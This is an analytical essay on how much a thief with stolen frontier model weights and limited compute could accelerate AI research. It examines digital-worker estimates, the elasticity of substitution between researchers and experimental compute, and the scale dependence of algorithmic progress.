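Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. One can estimate how many human workers a company's chips could replace by dividing the number of tokens the chips can produce in a day by the number that corresponds to one person's working day.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* makes this calculation for GPT-5 in October 2025. About 480,000 of OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 44 percent, were running models. Epoch AI made one estimate of their output from the chips' capacity and GPT-5's probable size, and another from the number of messages ChatGPT sends, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day.

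The number of tokens that equal a day of human work is much less certain. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI could run only 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

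*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of estimate for AI researchers. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ only thousands.

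These worker counts cover only tasks that the models can already do, and GPT-5 could not do most of a researcher's job. Chan and colleagues assume that a model with expert-level ability would cost about as much to run as today's models. It might cost much more, because the hardest research problems may require larger models that run for much longer.

OpenAI's spending suggests that useful research takes more tokens than these estimates assume. The company reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, that would buy 240 million tokens, nearly 500 times what Chan and colleagues allow for a day's research. The real number is probably much lower, since newer models can cost more and part of the bill is for input tokens. Still, nothing suggests that each OpenAI researcher now gets as much done as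 several hundred people. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

In Epoch AI's data, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A thief would not automatically benefit from all of this, because much of the fall comes from new models that do the same work with less compute. Until the thief improved the stolen weights, only better chips and better software for running the model would lower the thief's costs.

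### A thief with a tenth of OpenAI's compute

A chip that is running a copy of the model can't also be used for experiments or training. In OpenAI's 2024 budget, final training runs took only about a tenth of research and development compute. Companies weren't yet using AI agents heavily in research, and there are no good public figures on how they divide their compute today. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and running models as one of the most important unknowns that AI companies could clear up.

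Suppose a thief had 110,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of OpenAI's compute in October 2025. That is somewhat more than the Horinger data center has and about a twentieth of China's total. The table uses Epoch AI's ratio of workers to chips and generously assumes that the thief's hardware runs the model as efficiently as OpenAI's does.

| Share of chips running the model | Digital workers, low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | Chips left for experiments and training |
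|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 16,000 | 690,000 | 108,900 |
| 10% | 9,200 | 160,000 | 6.9 million | 99,000 |
| 44% (OpenAI's share) | 40,000 | 710,000 | 30 million | 61,600 |
| 100% | 92,000 | 1.6 million | 69 million | 0 |

On the central estimate, the thief could run ten thousand digital workers, a larger research staff than any AI company's, on about 690 of its chips, or 0.6 percent. On the low estimate, they would take 12,000 chips, or 11 percent, and a hundred thousand workers would need more chips than the thief has. If the stolen model needed ten times as many tokens for each day's research, as OpenAI's spending suggests it might, the thief could run only a tenth as many workers on the same chips under every estimate.

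The thief's one advantage over the victim is that it doesn't have to serve customers. OpenAI used 480,000 chips to run models in 2025, presumably most of them to answer the public's questions, which left about 620,000 for experiments and training. A thief with 110,000 chips would have only 10 percent of OpenAI's total, but if it used them all for research, it would have 18 percent as many as OpenAI had for that purpose.

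The thief could not give its new researchers many chips to work with. If a tenth of its chips ran the model, 160,000 digital workers would share the other 99,000 for experiments and training, or about 0.6 each. By comparison, if OpenAI had 3,000 human researchers, its 620,000 chips would come to about 200 each. An additional copy would probably contribute less than the experiment it displaced long before the thief had used all its chips to run copies.

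### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional account of how AI might develop, includes a theft much like this one. Early in 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at the leading American company. In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and has been concentrating its chips in a single national project. The theft brings the project closer to the American company but doesn't put it ahead, because the company goes on to develop Agent-3 and Agent-4. This outcome is invented, so it isn't evidence about a real theft, but it is consistent with the level effect described earlier.

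The compute estimates behind the story are more useful because anyone can rescale them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 percent of its compute. A thief with a tenth of the company's compute would need 60 percent of it to run as many copies at the same speed. That would leave the company with more than 23 times as much compute as the thief for experiments and training, although it has only ten times as much in total.

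## Can many automated researchers make up for a shortage of compute for experiments?

A stolen model can do the thinking and programming that human researchers would otherwise do, but it doesn't come with chips for experiments. On the central estimate above, a thief with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could run so many digital workers that each would have less than one chip to experiment with. This shortage would hardly matter if good researchers could learn what they need from a few small experiments. But if ideas have to be tried at scale to tell whether they work, most of those workers would spend their time waiting for results.

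The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Estimates for AI research range from about zero to 2.6, and the low and high estimates have very different consequences for a thief.

### How the elasticity works

The growth equation used earlier had a single research input, *E*. To separate labor from experiments, economists usually replace it with a formula that combines two inputs, here compute for experiments (*K*) and labor (*L*):

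E = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labor at the starting point. The examples here use γ = ½. Doubling both inputs always doubles *E*. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute, *K*, stays at 1 while a theft raises labor, *L*, from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½, and *E* rises to (½ + ½·10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and *E* rises only to 1/(½ + ½·0.01), or about 1.98. No amount of labor could then raise *E* above 2, because the compute term in the denominator stays at ½.

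| σ | Research input when labor rises 100-fold | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute caps what labor can achieve. When σ is near zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so a hundred times as many researchers with the same compute achieve almost nothing extra. The earlier rule of thumb, that labor must become four times as productive to double the pace of progress, corresponds to a σ of 1.

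### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, inferring it from how the companies responded to prices. Computing power keeps getting cheaper relative to researchers. A company will respond by buying much more compute per employee if it can easily swap one for the other, but will hardly change the mix if it needs them in fixed proportions. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise compute per employee by σ percent.

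The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 of them are DeepMind's. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these existed, and otherwise pieced together figures from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how many calculations the chips perform.

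Research compute was the hardest to measure, because companies rarely publish it. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute from its known models and assumed that research compute was always a third as large. They based this on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The budget figures given earlier suggest that OpenAI's research compute that year was nine times its training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but the estimate could be far off if the true ratio changed over the years.

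With compute as the input, σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labor and compute would then be strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version of the model that assumes researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, rather than just compute. They calculated the number of such experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make labor and large experiments almost perfect complements.

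Both results reflect the fact that companies have spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, and if companies shifted spending toward compute because it got cheaper, they must find it a good replacement for researchers. But models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on compute even as it got more expensive, presumably because they can't do without it.

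The near-zero estimate has a weakness beyond the small sample. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so every company in their data could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression. The estimate is near zero because, at a given level of training compute, companies' staff numbers did not respond to the relative price of labor. That may be because labor and experiments are complements, or because companies hired as fast as they could regardless of price.

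The high estimate is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. It drops to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when the price of compute is calculated another way, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. They also note that if compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer. In their later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call their findings inconclusive.

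This uncertainty matters a great deal for whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research input has an upper limit, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to start the acceleration.

### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

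*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, makes the most detailed case against a severe bottleneck, though Davidson describes the note as rough. It responds to an argument from Epoch AI that used an estimate from American manufacturing of the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily labor and capital can replace each other. With that estimate, 0.7, unlimited researchers could make AI progress only about six times as fast. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times. A σ of 0.83, near the upper end of those estimates, gives a limit of about 30 times.

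Forethought finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts even a limit of 30, because researchers with abundant labor could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, test ideas at smaller scale and optimize every piece of software involved. Factories have far fewer such opportunities, so figures from manufacturing probably overstate the bottleneck. These judgments rest on conversations with AI researchers rather than measurements.

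Economists' estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, but a stolen model might supply smarter or faster ones. In a survey cited in the note, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the typical one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but chips are probably a worse substitute for better researchers than for more researchers.

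Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Both research inputs would then grow without any new hardware. A skeptic could object that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models, which are also growing. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is evidence against a σ near zero, because in that case the many researchers companies hired over the same period could not have made up for the missing experiments.

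An estimate of σ taken near today's mix of inputs is a poor guide to extreme mixes. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while a thief with a research-automating model might raise that ratio a hundredfold or more. Commenters on the note extended this point by imagining a company with today's chips but only one slow researcher. Under the formula with a σ of 0.71, no amount of extra talent could make that company more than about six times as fast. But real companies, which have similar chips and thousands of staff, are surely far more than six times as fast as the imagined one.

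A defender of the formula can reply that the lone researcher's company is short only of labor, whereas real companies pay a lot for both researchers and chips, which suggests that both are scarce. That is a fair reply, but Chan and colleagues think progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. The reply therefore requires an odd coincidence, in which labor matters that much just below its present level and hardly at all just above it.

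Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would do little to slow a software acceleration in its early stages. Under the formula, however, the exact value of σ matters even early on. With a thousand times as much labor, which the note counts as early, research input rises 32-fold if σ is 1 but only about 10-fold if σ is 0.83. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

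### How well models choose experiments

Researchers can also make up for a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. This is part of "research taste", the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design and interpret experiments, but not how well they choose problems.

The test has eight tasks, including selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The model then proposes the next experiment. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, attempted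 the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts on each task. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

If the best expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

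This multiplier acts on compute rather than labor, turning *K* into 2.3·*K* in the formula, so it helps even when σ is near zero and extra workers don't help. If the result carried over to large-scale research, a thief whose human staff matched the best experts could get 2.3 times as much from its experiments by letting the stolen model choose them. But the stolen copy's multiplier would stay fixed, and if the trend continued, the victim's newest model would be twice as good three months later.

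Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more reasoning can replace some experiments, by making an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, reason between experiments instead of sitting idle. Its efficiency with experimental compute rose by 38 percent, while the total cost rose by 53 percent. This is close to a direct test of replacing experiments with labor, but the confidence interval for the efficiency change runs from 14 percent worse to 118 percent better. In another test, models predicted the results of experiments before anyone ran them. Accurate predictions would make some experiments unnecessary. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend would close 90 percent of it by late 2030.

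At small scale, chips may not be the main limit on today's automated researchers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Codex agent used H100s instead of older chips on eight research projects, the average review score for its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to the agent's experimental design. A better model could presumably have done more with the same hardware.

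These results don't show how much a model could save in research on the largest models. TasteVal's experiments ran one at a time on one chip, and scoring typically took less than ten minutes. Companies run many experiments in parallel on far larger systems, often without a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts never attempted this harder version, so it is unclear how much worse they would have done.

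The final results also improved more slowly than the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn found a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, when they compared only the models' final scores with the experts' and ignored compute use. Models are reaching a good result much sooner but aren't going far beyond it. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, which suggests that 40 hours on one chip is too little for people or models to invent something new.

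Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless worked out what their trend would mean if it held in frontier research. In a forecasting model from the team behind *AI 2027*, the trend raises the probability from 51 to 88 percent that improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate. They call this a naive extrapolation, which is fair, since nobody has yet run anything like TasteVal on a large cluster.

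### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves algorithms. Random assignment would solve a problem with the company data, in which chip prices, staff numbers and model sizes all changed together.

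To estimate σ, one would also have to vary labor. Suppose some teams get ten times as much compute as others, and half the teams in each group then double their labor. The formula predicts the following gains:

| σ | Gain from doubling labor with ample compute | Gain with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 73% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% |

A large difference between the two groups would therefore show whether σ is above or below 1. The tenfold range of compute would also be much wider than the variation behind most economic estimates, though still narrow compared with the range a thief might face.

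Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar experiment inside AI companies that randomizes the amounts of both labor and compute. It would be expensive, but replacing some of the human labor with AI agents would make it cheaper and closer to a thief's situation. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Managers may be wrong, but they make such decisions regularly, and their answers would be better informed than figures from manufacturing.

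Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, small experiments can replace large ones, and the near-zero estimate is much less persuasive. Only the few companies that can afford a frontier training run can check this at frontier scale, and they have little reason to publish what they find.

### What each value means for a thief

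Suppose that a stolen model gives the thief a hundred times as much labor as it had before. The table converts the gain into time, using the earlier formula for the lead and assuming that research input would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year. The last column shows how much labor the thief would need to match the research input of a company with ten times its compute that still relies on human researchers.

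| σ | Lead gained by the thief | Labor needed to match the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 years | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | 1.9 years | 10 times as much |
| 0.83 | 1.5 years | 81 times as much |
| 0.71 | 1.1 years | Cannot match it; reaches 57% at most |
| 0.1 | 3 weeks | Cannot match it; reaches 11% at most |

The lead varies only by a factor of two for values between 0.83 and 2, so a thief would gain a year or more under most of the values that Forethought or Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate would support. The theft becomes almost useless for research only when the value is near zero.

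These figures give compute and labor equal weight, which may overstate the thief's gain. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With that weight and a σ of 1, a hundredfold increase in labor raises research input only 4.6-fold, and the lead shrinks from 1.9 years to 1.3. The same adjustment cuts the returns to automated research by a factor of three, which makes self-sustaining acceleration harder.

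The company in the table has no automated researchers, but the victim of the theft would have the same model as the thief. If the victim had ten times as many chips as the thief and divided them in the same way, it would have ten times as much labor and experimental compute. The formula then gives it ten times the thief's research input, whatever the value of σ. The elasticity determines how much the thief gains relative to its own past and to rivals without such a model, but not how far it lags behind the victim.

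The value of σ should also affect how the thief uses its chips. If σ is well below 1, the thief should run only as many copies of the model as its experiments can keep busy and use nearly all its chips for experiments. A secret program with few chips would then look much like an ordinary research laboratory with an excellent staff. If σ is above 1, the thief can sensibly run many more copies and let them think longer before each test.

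The long-run growth rate depends on whether a growing supply of labor can keep making up for a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, it can't, and premise 1 holds unless the thief keeps choosing better experiments or finding algorithms that let experiments use less compute. Such algorithms would help only if experiments did not have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

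## Do better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs?

The growth equation treats algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training compute as separate quantities, so a thief with few chips could in principle compensate with better methods. But some of the most valuable methods give their full benefit only in large training runs. If most methods are like that, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is really compute growth, and a thief who has the victim's methods but not its chips benefits less from those methods than the victim does.

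### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe *A* directly, so they work it out from what is left over. Economists do the same with technology. They calculate how much growth comes from additional workers and machines, credit the rest to better technology, and call it the Solow residual. For AI, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, the usual assumption is:

C = A · T

Here *C* is an index of capability and *T* is training compute. If capability rises sixfold while training compute doubles, *A* must have tripled. Better data raises *A* just as better algorithms do, and any error in the compute figures also changes it.

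The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, the paper found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, an almost threefold improvement in efficiency each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

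Later estimates for the whole training process are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.5 times a year, from Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 forecasting paper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by the lead author of the 2024 study, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives a final estimate of about 20. This estimate is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because a later developer can train on the outputs of existing models.

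All these figures are shaky. One method compares the compute used by models of similar ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this comparison would mean that compute requirements were falling fivefold a month, or 244 million-fold a year.

Statistical models avoid such absurdities but need strong assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods also tend to have more compute, its estimate is biased, and Epoch AI reports an argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6-fold algorithmic progress a year when it infers the value of extra compute from models in the same family, but 3.5-fold when it uses all models with known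 training compute. The lower estimate probably counts some gains from better algorithms as gains from compute, since newer models usually have both better algorithms and more compute.

The higher estimates are also hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. If methods had become 10 times as efficient each year, they would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

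### Testing the methods by experiment

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods had produced these gains. They took a small Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. They replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, the method of encoding word order, and the normalization steps that keep the network's numbers in a manageable range.

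Most of these changes made training less than twice as efficient, and their gains overlapped. The full set, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76 times. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

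Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a low level of accuracy and 29 times as much at a higher one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of leading models gives an advantage of about 77 times in 2017 and several hundred times by 2023.

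A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data had a similar effect. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that training data should grow as fast as model size. The two rules work about equally well in fairly small runs, but by 2023 the newer one improved compute efficiency at the frontier by a factor of 3.7.

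Together, the known improvements give a gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 training budgets, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For someone limited to training runs of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than computer chips improve in a decade under Moore's law.

This makes it hard to speak of a single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer uses the same modern Transformer every year, invents nothing, and expands its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. Its algorithmic efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer.

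The dependence on scale fits into a simple formula:

A = B · T^θ

*B* stands for the methods a developer knows, and θ (theta) measures how strongly their value depends on the size of the training run. The 63 percent figure implies a θ of about 0.35, so the same methods become about 2.2 times as efficient when the training run is ten times as large. The growth rate of *A* is then g_B + θ·g_T, and the second term falls to zero when training compute stops growing.

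Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the same study to estimate how much of the measured progress would remain if training compute had not grown. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training compute grew, but only about every 13 months for runs fixed at 10^18 operations. The Transformer accounts for almost all of the progress at that fixed size.

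The weakest part of this evidence is the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues extended results from runs of at most about 10^18 operations to budgets of more than 10^22, and over that distance small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain.

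The study also covers no innovations after 2023. The online forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists newer methods that the experiments left out, from DeepSeek and from Kimi K2, another Chinese model. These methods include a compressed form of the Transformer's attention mechanism and training models to predict several tokens at once.

That objection is fair, but untested methods may also depend on scale. One of those listed is an advanced form of mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies that estimate the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs, and in both studies it grows with compute.

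### Progress after compute stops growing

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues takes scale dependence to its extreme:

C = min(A, T) · T

min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. If training compute stops growing at 100 while researchers keep improving A, min(A, T) cannot rise above 100.

| Algorithmic efficiency (*A*) | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
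|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Capability keeps rising with *A* under the usual formula, but under the other it never exceeds T², which is 10,000 when training compute is 100, however good the algorithms become. The surplus improvements in algorithms become useful once training compute increases. If *A* is 10,000 and training compute rises from 100 to 1,000, capability rises 100-fold under this formula but only tenfold under the usual one.

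Suppose the victim has an *A* of 100 and training compute of 100, while the thief has training compute of 10. Even with all the victim's methods, the thief can train a model with a capability of only 100, compared with the victim's 10,000. If the thief's own *A* was already 10, it gains nothing from the stolen methods for now.

The stolen weights have a capability of 10,000 on anyone's chips, but the thief can't train a better model from scratch until its own compute exceeds 100. If its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's stock of AI chips, it would reach that level in about 1.9 years. Under the usual formula, it could instead train a better model on its existing chips by raising *A* more than tenfold. The thief could also improve the stolen model sooner by training it further, which neither formula covers.

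The AI Futures Model, built by the team behind *AI 2027*, gives a less extreme forecast. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, the model predicts that an automated coder (an AI system that can take over the programming at an AI company) will arrive in 2030. If training and experimental compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the predicted arrival moves to 2039, so the remaining progress takes about four times as long.

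Part of the delay occurs because training runs stop getting larger. Algorithmic progress also slows, because about 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from experimental compute, according to a rough calculation by one of the model's developers. This second effect is gradual because research effort stays at the level it had reached when compute stopped growing, and progress slows only as researchers miss the experiments that extra chips would have allowed.

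The delay therefore depends heavily on when compute stops growing. If it stops at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year later than it would with growing compute. A thief with a model that can automate research would already be past this point, so the next stage, from an automated coder to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans), is more relevant. In the forecasting model, that stage takes about 16 months if compute keeps growing, about four years if growth stops in 2029, and well over five years if it stops in 2027.

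On this forecast, a thief with a fixed stock of chips would still make dramatic progress, but at most a third as fast as usual. The forecast's settings come partly from surveys and interviews, so its exact dates mean little. The slowdown could also be larger, since Epoch AI knows of no model of self-accelerating software progress that explicitly counts larger training runs as a source of better software.

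### Would a shortage of chips produce different methods?

Developers may have found scale-dependent methods because they were increasing their compute. A company whose compute grows every year has much more reason to look for methods that do well in large runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world where people know exactly which designs would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use them. Perhaps the only reason we don't live in that world is that people short of compute have no incentive to look for such designs and no way to test them.

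Research goes where the incentives are, which economists call directed technical change. A thief with a fixed stock of chips could have its automated researchers look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

There is some evidence that such methods exist. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in that period, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Some of this drop may reflect small models trained on the outputs of large ones, since training figures usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

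Epoch AI suspects that methods able to replace larger training runs are hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. That argument is weak if nobody had much reason to look, but Chinese developers have had a reason since the American export controls of 2022. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Their data exclude DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, because they leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

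Better data may be a more promising way for a thief to improve a stolen model than better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because developers changed their algorithms rather little between 2022 and 2024 but greatly improved their training data. They replaced raw web pages with filtered, targeted and often machine-written text. Epoch AI finds this persuasive, partly because capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026 although training compute grew little, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

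In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. Training was 12 times as efficient with the newest data as with the oldest, but only 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest. The gains from data hardly depended on which recipe they used.

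Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, so some data clearly works well in small runs. But together the two sources improved efficiency by only 57 percent a year, far less than the standard estimate of a threefold gain. Patel and Han think this is partly because their runs were too small to benefit from methods that depend on scale. They argue that much of the research on model design made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory.

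Gains from better data might also shrink as models grow. A large model can learn from the good parts of its training text even when much of the rest is mediocre, while a small model has less capacity to spare. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. Most of the public datasets that Patel and Han compared are also selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can improve the data only so much.

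A stolen model could help improve training data. Automated researchers can filter a dataset in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that works best. They can also write new training material. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it. Data work also suits a thief with few chips because many of the gains show up in small training runs, though the thief would have to check that they hold in larger ones.

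### Frontier methods without frontier chips

At the frontier, private methods seem to matter much less than chips. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from their first period, Meta's Llama 2, with the best from their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between the two, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by the whole industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. Higher compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and its growth more than accounts for the entire improvement between the two models. These results probably overstate the role of compute, since a run of GPT-4.5's size would have failed without methods developed to keep large runs stable. The training figures for OpenAI and other secretive companies are also outside estimates.

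Private methods can still be valuable to a thief. The statistical results imply that OpenAI used compute about 10 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Anthropic about 9 times. But both estimates are so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero, and models from the same company often differed in efficiency by more than the estimated advantage.

With a θ of 0.35, a thief that had all the victim's methods and a tenth of its training compute would be about 45 percent as efficient as the victim. Its effective compute would therefore be 4.5 percent of the victim's instead of 10 percent. This handicap is much less severe than the complete standstill in the extreme formula.

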